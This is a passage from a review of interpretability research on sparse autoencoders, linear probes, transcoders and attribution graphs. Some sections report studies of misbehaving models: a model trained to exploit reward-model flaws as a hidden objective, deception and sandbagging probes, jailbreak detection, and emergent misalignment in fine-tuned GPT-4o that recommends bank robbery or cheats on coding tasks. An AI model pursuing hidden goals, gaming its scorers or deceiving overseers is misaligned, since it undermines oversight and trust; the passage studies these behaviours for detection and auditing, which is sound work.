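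Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were partly right, and they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of SAEs than it first appears. But the linear probe is still the better choice for detecting harmful requests today, whichever explanation is right.

### What the team decided

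The team described the probing results as disheartening but not sufficient reason on their own to change course. It also considered AxBench, the results from the 113 datasets and the earlier attempt to remove dangerous knowledge with SAEs. The successes with clear baselines, such as Benchify's regular expressions, mostly involved simple concepts that an SAE could be expected to capture. The researchers argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find convincing tasks on which they outperform other methods.

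The team decided to do less fundamental SAE research, meaning work to understand and improve SAEs themselves, at least in the short term. They did not give up using SAEs, and said that SAEs were not useless and that other people should continue to work on them. They expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour in a model, and would consider returning to the research if they found an especially promising direction or if others made progress on the main faults.

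In the post, the team also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, because much of that investment had made sense only if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability. The team predicted that related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon". Its experiment did not include any of those methods, so the prediction relied on the faults they were thought to share with SAEs.

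Smith and colleagues named three areas they would explore instead. One was model diffing, which compares two versions of a model, for example before and after further training, to find out what changed. Another was studying model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait such as deceptiveness. The third was interpreting "thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

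The Google DeepMind team advised researchers who kept working on SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It recommended choosing a known fault, working out why it occurs, and checking whether a change fixes it, as the Matryoshka design had done for absorption. It also suggested making SAEs that need much less compute, even if their quality drops somewhat. That makes sense for a tool that only has to be useful, but it would have been a strange goal when researchers were hoping for a complete list of a model's concepts.

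The same post included some unfinished SAE research. The team criticised average description scores for ignoring how active each latent is, a criticism Zhang and Wang later made too. In an extreme case, an SAE could rebuild every activation with a few thousand unreadable latents and fill the rest of a large dictionary with latents for particular pairs of tokens. Its average score would be excellent, even though the latents it used to rebuild most activations would be unreadable. The team proposed weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

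The usual sparsity penalty limits only the average number of latents active on a token, so a few can be active very often if others are active rarely. Adding a penalty on very frequent latents removed most of them and made reconstruction only slightly worse. A reader objected that the frequent latents might reflect something real in the model, and that splitting them up could improve the scores while making the dictionary less accurate. The researchers agreed this was plausible and said they would probably have checked further if they had been continuing with SAEs.

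Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter about the decision in a public conversation, *White-box Methods for AI Control*. When Josh Clymer of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked whether the team had given up on SAEs, Nanda answered "Basically". But his longer explanation matched the post. He still considered SAEs one of several useful tools, especially for generating hypotheses, and did not want the field to abandon them. He generally advised trying the simplest baseline first, and prompting had solved the last two problems the team had tried.

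### Reactions to the decision

Some critics treated the decision as evidence against much more than SAEs. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to understand them by starting from their smallest parts. Their newsletter wrongly said that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability itself. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly refers to SAEs.

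The essay cites the harmful-intent result in support of its argument, but the best-performing method was a linear probe, which also uses the model's internal activity. Representation engineering, the approach the essay favors, likewise studies patterns of activity across many neurons. The result therefore supports the essay's preference for studying such patterns over listing a model's parts in detail, but it gives no reason to stop studying models' internals.

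A short post called *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* drew a more modest lesson from the decision, citing it as a sign that interpretability is harder than people expect. The post argued that research fields often change direction, but that if powerful AI is coming soon, there is time for only a few such changes.

Interpretability researchers disagreed about what the experiment had tested. In a discussion on the social network X, which Marks copied into the comments on the team's post, Tom McGrath of Goodfire said the attraction of SAEs was that they learn without labels and can therefore reveal something new. Nanda replied that people had originally also hoped SAEs would represent each concept crisply and break activations down completely. He thought an SAE that did both would have done better on this task.

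Marks doubted this, because even if an SAE separated every concept perfectly, a probe that used only a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. On this view, the experiment tested the general idea that classifiers are more reliable when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and its failure is little evidence against SAEs in particular. Marks also regarded a linear probe as an ordinary classifier if nobody examines the direction it learns, and so thought the probe's better performance should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole, not only for SAEs. Arthur Conmy, one of the post's co-authors, had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general.

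Nanda answered that a large gap still looks bad for SAEs, whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE failed to find it. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide which tool to use or fund. Marks's objection matters more to someone trying to learn whether a better SAE would have succeeded, which the experiment cannot show. Nanda also said the team disagreed about how much weight to give the result.

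### Choosing components by their meaning

Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person who understands the latents decides which ones the probe may use. An algorithm that picks the most predictive latents may select one for question marks, which a person would recognize as irrelevant to harm. Human selection could be valuable when nobody can collect data that separates the right cue from the wrong one. For example, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer its user believes. A participant in the discussion questioned how often this problem would arise if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

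In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested a similar idea without SAEs. They trained probes on role-play scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B was either honest or deceptive, then tested them on other kinds of deception. They split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A language model classified each component as capturing either a general contrast or something specific to the role-play data, based on the examples with the highest and lowest values on that component. They kept 19 components and trained a new probe on those alone.

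On reports that concealed insider trading, choosing components by meaning raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. The best selection found using labelled examples of the new task scored 0.929, so choosing by meaning closed 78% of the gap. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly at a task, it raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662, closing only 25% of the gap. The results support Marks's argument that meaning can guide the choice of components, at least sometimes. But ordinary principal components were enough, so the results do not show that this requires an SAE.

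### Drawing a strategy from one easy task

A linear probe scored 0.999 on the harmful-intent task, so SAEs could only match it or do worse. The experiment therefore could not reveal an advantage that SAEs might have on a harder problem. It could still show that they fell short of the probe, and that result surprised the team.

A harder test also ranked linear probes above SAE probes. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts and tested probes on each dataset after training them on the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.996 on sources seen in training and 0.912 on unseen ones, where SAE probes scored 0.838. Depending on the model, between 28% and 44% of the most important latents were useful only because of which datasets were in the training data. This fits the team's idea that latents also capture spurious correlations,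 although Fomin notes in a later paper that these latents do not account for the drop in performance.

These results also qualify the post's other conclusion, that linear probes take little compute and work extremely well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate Alpaca's instructions from one of two sets of harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but detected at most 43% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and in some cases almost none. When the researchers made harmful requests harmless by replacing the dangerous part, for example changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread, the probes still classified most of them as harmful. Rephrasing the harmless versions removed most of these errors, so the probes had learned how harmful requests are usually worded.

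Google DeepMind's probe probably avoided this problem partly because its training data included jailbreaks and harmless text that looked harmful, and the team had removed cues like the question marks. The measures also differ. AUROC depends only on whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones, while accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, which can be wrong for a new dataset even when the ranking is good.

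A reader of the March post also objected that the test measured whether the SAE had learned a human category, when the model might use a slightly different concept, which the reader called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that found this concept would score worse on a human-labelled benchmark but might better predict the model's behaviour. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict refusals.

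In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) came close to running that test. They found a small set of latents that influence whether a model refuses, trained a probe on those latents using plain requests, and tested it partly on successful jailbreaks. On Gemma 2 2B, the sparse probe scored 0.86, compared with 0.68 for a linear probe on the full activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.75 and 0.51.

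These numbers seem to contradict Google DeepMind's because the two experiments counted different answers as correct. Yeo and colleagues wanted the probe to classify a successful jailbreak as harmless, because the model had not refused it. Llama's linear probe did so for only 3% of these prompts. It called the other 97% harmful, which would have been correct in Google DeepMind's experiment. The linear probe was also trained on labels for harm, not refusal, so the comparison does not show that SAEs predict refusals better than a probe trained to predict them. It does show that a few well-chosen latents can track the model's behaviour when that behaviour does not match the human category of harm.

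Detecting harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources was still an open problem in late 2026, and one of the simplest improvements did not involve SAEs. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and trained the probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC across nine datasets by up to about four points, and raised Llama's AUROC on HarmBench from 81 to 91 out of 100. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking whether they were malicious. The method extends the approach that Tillman and Mossing preferred to SAE probes a month after Google DeepMind's decision.

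## Transcoders and attribution graphs: from listing concepts to tracing computation, 2025

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of its SAE research, and it did not expect transcoders to transform interpretability either. That same month, Anthropic published two papers that used transcoders to trace how a model arrives at an answer. SAEs had done worse than other methods in tests of detecting and steering concepts, but those tests do not measure how well a method traces a model's steps to an answer.

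### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE describes the state of a model at one layer. If a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", an SAE might show that a latent for Texas was active partway through, but not whether the word "Dallas" activated it or whether the model used it to produce "Austin".

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the activation at each token separately. The MLP consists of many neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. If a researcher trains one SAE before an MLP and another after it, it is hard to work out how the first set of latents produces the second, because an SAE latent usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find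 Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024).

For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of two latents. Raising a from 0 to 1 does nothing when b is 0, but raises the neuron's output by 1 when b is 1. The influence of a depends on what else is active, so no single number describes it. With thousands of neurons, a map of these influences either becomes unmanageably large or holds only for one text.

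### Three kinds of transcoder

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It has the same design as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x, and its decoder's output, ŷ = D f + c, is a prediction of the MLP's output:

loss = ‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives this loss and applies transcoders to models of biological cells. The loss differs from the SAE loss only in its target, so a transcoder has to learn what the MLP does to an activation.

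Once a transcoder replaces the MLP, the direct influence of one latent on a later one is easy to calculate. Suppose a latent has a value of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a latent in a later layer has encoder weights of (1, 0.5). The first latent adds 2 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 2 to the second's input through the residual stream. The first latent's value depends on the text, but the weight in brackets, here 1, is the same for every text.

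A skip transcoder adds a linear shortcut from the input to the output, so that ŷ = D f + S x + c. The matrix S is learned without a sparsity penalty, and the loss is otherwise the same. The shortcut can model the linear part of the MLP's computation, leaving the latents to model the rest. This lowers the reconstruction error without making the latents less interpretable.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a model that keeps strengthening the same piece of information produces a long chain of nearly identical latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

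ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} f_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(α ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ f_{ℓ,i})

Here y_ℓ is the real MLP output at layer ℓ, f_k holds the latents that take their input at layer k, and D_{k→ℓ} holds their output directions for layer ℓ. The vector d_{ℓ,i} joins all the output directions of one latent, and α is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty increases little when an already strongly active latent grows further. This should limit the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

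| Method | What it reads | What it tries to produce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Skip transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP, with help from a linear shortcut |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | All the MLP outputs, each from latents at that layer and earlier ones |

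### A line of work older than the negative results

Dunefsky and two colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, published their transcoder paper in June 2024, seven months before AxBench. They trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, interpretable and faithful to the model as SAEs. They also used transcoders to trace computations through MLPs. Anthropic's cross-layer design also had a 2024 forerunner, the crosscoder, which is a sparse dictionary that can cover several layers at once.

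Ameisen and colleagues list poor performance at classification and steering among the known problems of SAEs, along with absorption and shrinkage. But they say they use transcoders because SAEs "decompose representations rather than computations". They describe a two-stage plan to first find the parts of a model and then work out how the parts interact. Transcoders belong to the second stage, so Anthropic would probably have turned to them even if SAEs had outperformed probes.

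By early 2025, a comparison using the same model and data had also found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than SAE latents. But interpretability scores had been a poor guide to how useful SAEs were, so the higher scores are only weak evidence that transcoders are more useful.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides stronger evidence, from a model whose MLPs are sparse by design. Each MLP output combines a few vectors from a fixed dictionary, so there is a correct answer to find. An SAE of the right size could represent that dictionary exactly. The transcoder's task is harder because it must produce the MLP output without receiving it as input. It still did better than the SAE on every metric in every configuration, including with a Matryoshka design. This suggests that learning to imitate a computation finds better components than learning to reconstruct its output, at least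 in a model built this way.

### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with its transcoder gives what they call a replacement model.

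Using the latents alone, the replacement for the research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out easy cases. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model, with an average of 88 active latents per token, and about 21.7% for Haiku, with an average of 235.

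To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. They measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at each layer and token, and add it back as a constant. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the latents work the way the original model does. In the graph, the corrections appear as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained.

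The researchers also freeze attention, holding fixed how much each token attended to each other token on that prompt, and they fix the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations. This makes all direct influences between latents linear, so the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the attribution graph. A contribution is the source's value times a weight, as in the example above, but the weight now also includes routes through attention.

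Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the absolute size of each arrow and scale the arrows into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the table of scaled arrows, the strength of a path is the product of its arrows, and the total influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then remove weak arrows between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 arrows. They then group the remaining latents by hand. In a graph for an acronym, for example, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one.

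The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers turn down a group of latents in that model, often to a negative multiple of their normal values, and check whether later latents and the output change as predicted. Freezing attention makes this test easier to pass because it almost guarantees the direct effect of one latent on the next, so the informative results are the effects further along, especially on the model's answer.

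### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Haiku's answer to the question about Dallas. The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for naming a capital to activate latents that promote the word "Austin". The other route was a direct connection.

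When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, but the latents for naming a capital barely changed. The model then gave the capital of another state. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

The researchers also ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the latents for California. When they turned down the Texas latents in the original prompt and turned up the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". An SAE could also have provided a Texas latent for a similar swap, but the graph showed which latents were worth swapping and predicted what would happen to the others.

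A rhyming couplet gave a less obvious result than the Texas example. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to choose its rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a different line that ended in "habit", while the same kind of change at other tokens had no effect on the last word. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

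### When the graphs are informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, since they had no objective measure of insight. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

Many failures come from freezing attention. When Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph mainly attributed the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". It left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step happened in attention. In another graph, for a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

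A graph also normally shows only active latents, but sometimes it matters that a latent is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and latents for familiar people suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues could find such latents only by comparing prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented Michael Batkin.

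The researchers separately tested whether the graph matches the original model's mechanism. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. They also disturbed both the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Later tests using adversarial ablation raised more doubts about faithfulness.

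Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read but may add to this problem. For an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, a graph from separate transcoders had a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. The longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other, and if the model really does this, the simpler graph does not show it.

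Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit. Finding nothing dangerous in a set of graphs is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Replications

Other groups could soon try the method. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for open models, built mainly by participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Neuronpedia hosted an interface. The library's first version included separate-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind later included transcoders in Gemma Scope 2.

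In August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint review of this research. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) describes the review as covering extensions, perspectives and future directions. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Gemma 2 2B turned out to reach "Austin" both through "Texas" and directly. A graph of a small Llama model showed latents that track where a clause ends. These latents help determine whether the model continues a fragment like "Because the suspect changed the file" with a comma or with "was discarded".

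The joint review also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2 using a "replacement score", the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than separate ones with a similar number of parameters, but not dramatically. As with SAEs, imitating the model more closely did not necessarily explain it better. Skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately but did not give significantly better graphs on GPT-2. Further training to imitate the model's predictions cut the difference from the original by more than a third, but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

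Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a more demanding test, because researchers already knew part of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to supply a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress numbers below the starting year and promote higher ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents and built an attribution graph for this prompt. The transcoder matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time.

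The graph identified relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but the mechanism looked messier. One of the most influential latents promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year ended in 11. A third promoted low numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases like "pros and cons", just before the second word of the pair.

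Goodfire chose all of these latents from one prompt, and combining several prompts might have given a cleaner picture. But the joint review describes a similar problem with addition. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show latents for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The review says transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

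This also limits what an intervention can prove. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The latents clearly affect the last digit, but they could do so even if they were fragments of a helix and the model's own method were simpler than the graph suggests.

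### What to compare a graph with

Smith and colleagues grouped transcoders with SAEs because they expected both to have the same strengths and weaknesses. In the discussion of their post, a participant, apparently a co-author, compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which give a useful first look at data but often divide it in odd places. The participant argued that once someone has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better.

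Transcoders share some of the faults of SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. Latents also became more specific as the transcoder grew, as they do in SAEs. Researchers group latents by hand partly to work around this splitting of concepts across latents.

But the participant in the discussion praised Anthropic's papers as a way to generate hypotheses. They liked the pruning, the tools for exploring graphs, and the acceptance that people would need to correct the results, since the method no longer depended on finding a model's true concepts. Their remaining doubt was whether methods that need less compute would generate hypotheses equally well. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an Nvidia H100 chip takes about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800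 for the 9B version. Someone who only wants to ask the model questions doesn't need to train one.

The main reply to the objection is that tracing has no simple probing baseline, because a linear probe can detect a concept someone has already named but can't show how the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues accept that probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but they expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest part.

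Their study of a model with a hidden goal illustrates the difference. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Latents for the scoring flaws were active throughout its conversations, so a probe for that concept would have pointed to those flaws as the explanation. The graph showed that most of the push towards chocolate came from other sources, including latents for herbs and other recipe contexts. Training had apparently also given the model a more direct habit of recommending chocolate. The hidden goal still mattered, because turning down its latents changed the answer to "vegetables".

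Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. They also say that many of their findings surprised them, but they did not record predictions in advance or run a blind comparison, so their account is weak evidence that graphs generate hypotheses better or faster than other methods.

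Even without a linear probe, researchers could make a fair comparison with other methods, such as asking a language model to guess the steps, studying how answers change across many prompts, or reading a model's written reasoning. The joint review suggests measuring how long people using different tools take to get from a puzzling behaviour to a correct, tested explanation. A respondent to Subhash and Josh's post had similarly hoped for practical tasks that good circuit discovery would make possible.

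Another baseline is to build the graph from the model's own neurons, which doesn't require training a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues expected this to yield useful insights, although both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on their measures. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with neurons and got similar results. Other researchers still used transcoders, for example to study planning in the Qwen-3 models (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). But if neurons are often good enough, much of the value of Anthropic's method comes from tracing and testing influences, and less from a better dictionary.

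## Teams that kept using sparse autoencoders, and for what

Google DeepMind's team cut back its research on SAEs but expected them to remain useful for investigating puzzling model behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and several university groups kept using SAEs in 2025 and 2026, mostly for this purpose. The main defence of SAEs was that the negative results came from testing them on the wrong sort of task.

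### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends sparse autoencoders by distinguishing tasks that start with a known concept from tasks that look for unknown ones. In AxBench, in the study of 113 datasets and in the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, someone first names a concept, and the method then has to detect, add or delete it. In a discovery task, the method has to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask why some headlines get more clicks than others. The answer can be a familiar concept such as surprise, which the researcher may not know beforehand predicts clicks.

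Peng and colleagues give two reasons why SAEs should do better at discovery. First, fewer other methods can do it. Probes and steering prompts need a concept to start from, while an SAE supplies thousands of candidates that nobody had to name. Second, mistakes do less harm. A latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still suggest that protests matter. The researcher can have people or a language model mark every headline about protests and check the correlation without the SAE. This check catches bad suggestions, but the SAE may still miss a concept if absorption leaves it without a usable latent.

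The distinction fits most of the early results, with exceptions on both sides. Rakuten's classifiers detect names and addresses, which are clearly known concepts, and SAE probes did better there than probes on raw activations. The title of Peng and colleagues' paper originally ended with the words "Not to Act on Known Concepts". The version published in 2026 drops those words and acknowledges increasingly positive results on known concepts.

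Discovery is also possible without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found their misleading punctuation cue again by running an ordinary probe over general text. Of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite, only one was compared with baselines. The other, Anthropic's attribution graphs, used transcoders and had no controlled comparison with other ways of generating hypotheses.

### Hypotheses from collections of text

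That success was a method Movva and colleagues published earlier in 2025. It starts with texts that each have a score, such as headlines scored by engagement. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. They then pick the latents that best predict the score, using a statistical method such as LASSO, a regression that sets most weights to zero. A language model compares texts on which a latent is strongly active with texts on which it is inactive, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement.

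Peng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the method, report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting short phrases, or selecting directly from the embeddings. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. In the human preference data used to train chatbots, the method revealed that raters often favoured toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

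Social scientists have started to build on this. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE-based hypotheses with formal tests of many hypotheses at once. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for other variables. This would help if, say, a headline's subject affected both its wording and how many clicks it got.

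In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on data from language models. The team included Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had both worked on Google DeepMind's March post. The researchers ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value of each of the 65,536 latents in an SAE from Goodfire. The documents could come from any model, because Llama was used only to process them. To compare two collections, the researchers calculated the share of documents in each that activated a given latent, then looked for the latents with the largest differences.

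They first tried this on collections whose differences they already knew. A language model scored the top five latents 1 if they matched the known difference, 0.5 if they were related and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. They then compared answers from xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other models. The share of answers that clarified ambiguities was about 20 percentage points higher for Grok-4. For example, when a riddle about a carton of eggs ended by asking about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch and asked for more context.

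For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read pairs of answers, propose differences, and then either summarise or cluster those differences. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the language model baselines cost two to eight times as much. In another test, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE found the combinations, but a language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

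This is some of the best evidence for SAEs as discovery tools, because it compares them with a method people really use. But Jiang and colleagues built the baselines themselves and mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model from 2025, so baselines with a stronger model might do better. The SAE method also relies on a language model to label latents and summarise the results. And because the method is used to find patterns in text, the latents only need to sort documents in useful ways, and it hardly matters whether they match the concepts Llama uses.

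### A hidden objective

Discovering an unknown fault in a model is harder. In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether people could do this. Four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. The model, which Lindsey and colleagues also studied with attribution graphs, had been trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. Three teams found the objective, using SAEs, carefully chosen prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed.

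The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, so the game's results don't show how much of their success came from the SAEs rather than the data. The data included documents describing the scoring flaws, and a team could find those by searching the text and have much of the answer without looking inside the model. SAEs would be more valuable in an audit where nothing in the data described the objective. The game did not test that case by giving a team an SAE but not the data.

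### OpenAI's persona latents

OpenAI used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment, a known fault in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, among other subjects. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model listed robbing a bank first.

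The researchers had an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from a middle layer. They narrowed these down as follows:

1. Run the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and rank the latents by how much their average activity rose.
2. Take 1,000 of the latents that rose most and steer the original model with each.
3. Keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment, adjusting the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
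4. Read the texts on which these ten are most active.

The strongest latent responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate morally questionable characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this imitation because it makes bad advice more likely. The model would then also show the characters' other habits.

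The "toxic persona" latent also gave an early warning. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

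Wang and colleagues say that they made progress faster with the SAE than with simpler methods of studying activations, though their own experience is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They also describe the case as relatively easy, because they already knew the misbehaviour, could reproduce it, and had a version of the model from just before a short round of fine-tuning. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcastic persona latents were still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know what to look for might have become suspicious after reading through those latents, but would have needed to test the behaviour to show that the latents caused it.

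In December 2025, OpenAI published two follow-ups. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, started from the problem that the latents whose activity changes most need not cause the behaviour. Steering with all two million would take too much computing power, so they estimated each latent's effect on an answer with

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

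Here a is the activation, ā its average over many prompts, and d the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. Suppose the activation extends 3 units further along d than average, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.5. The attribution is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so removing the excess should raise the loss by about 1.5 and make the answer less likely. The estimate is poor if the effect levels off within those 3 units.

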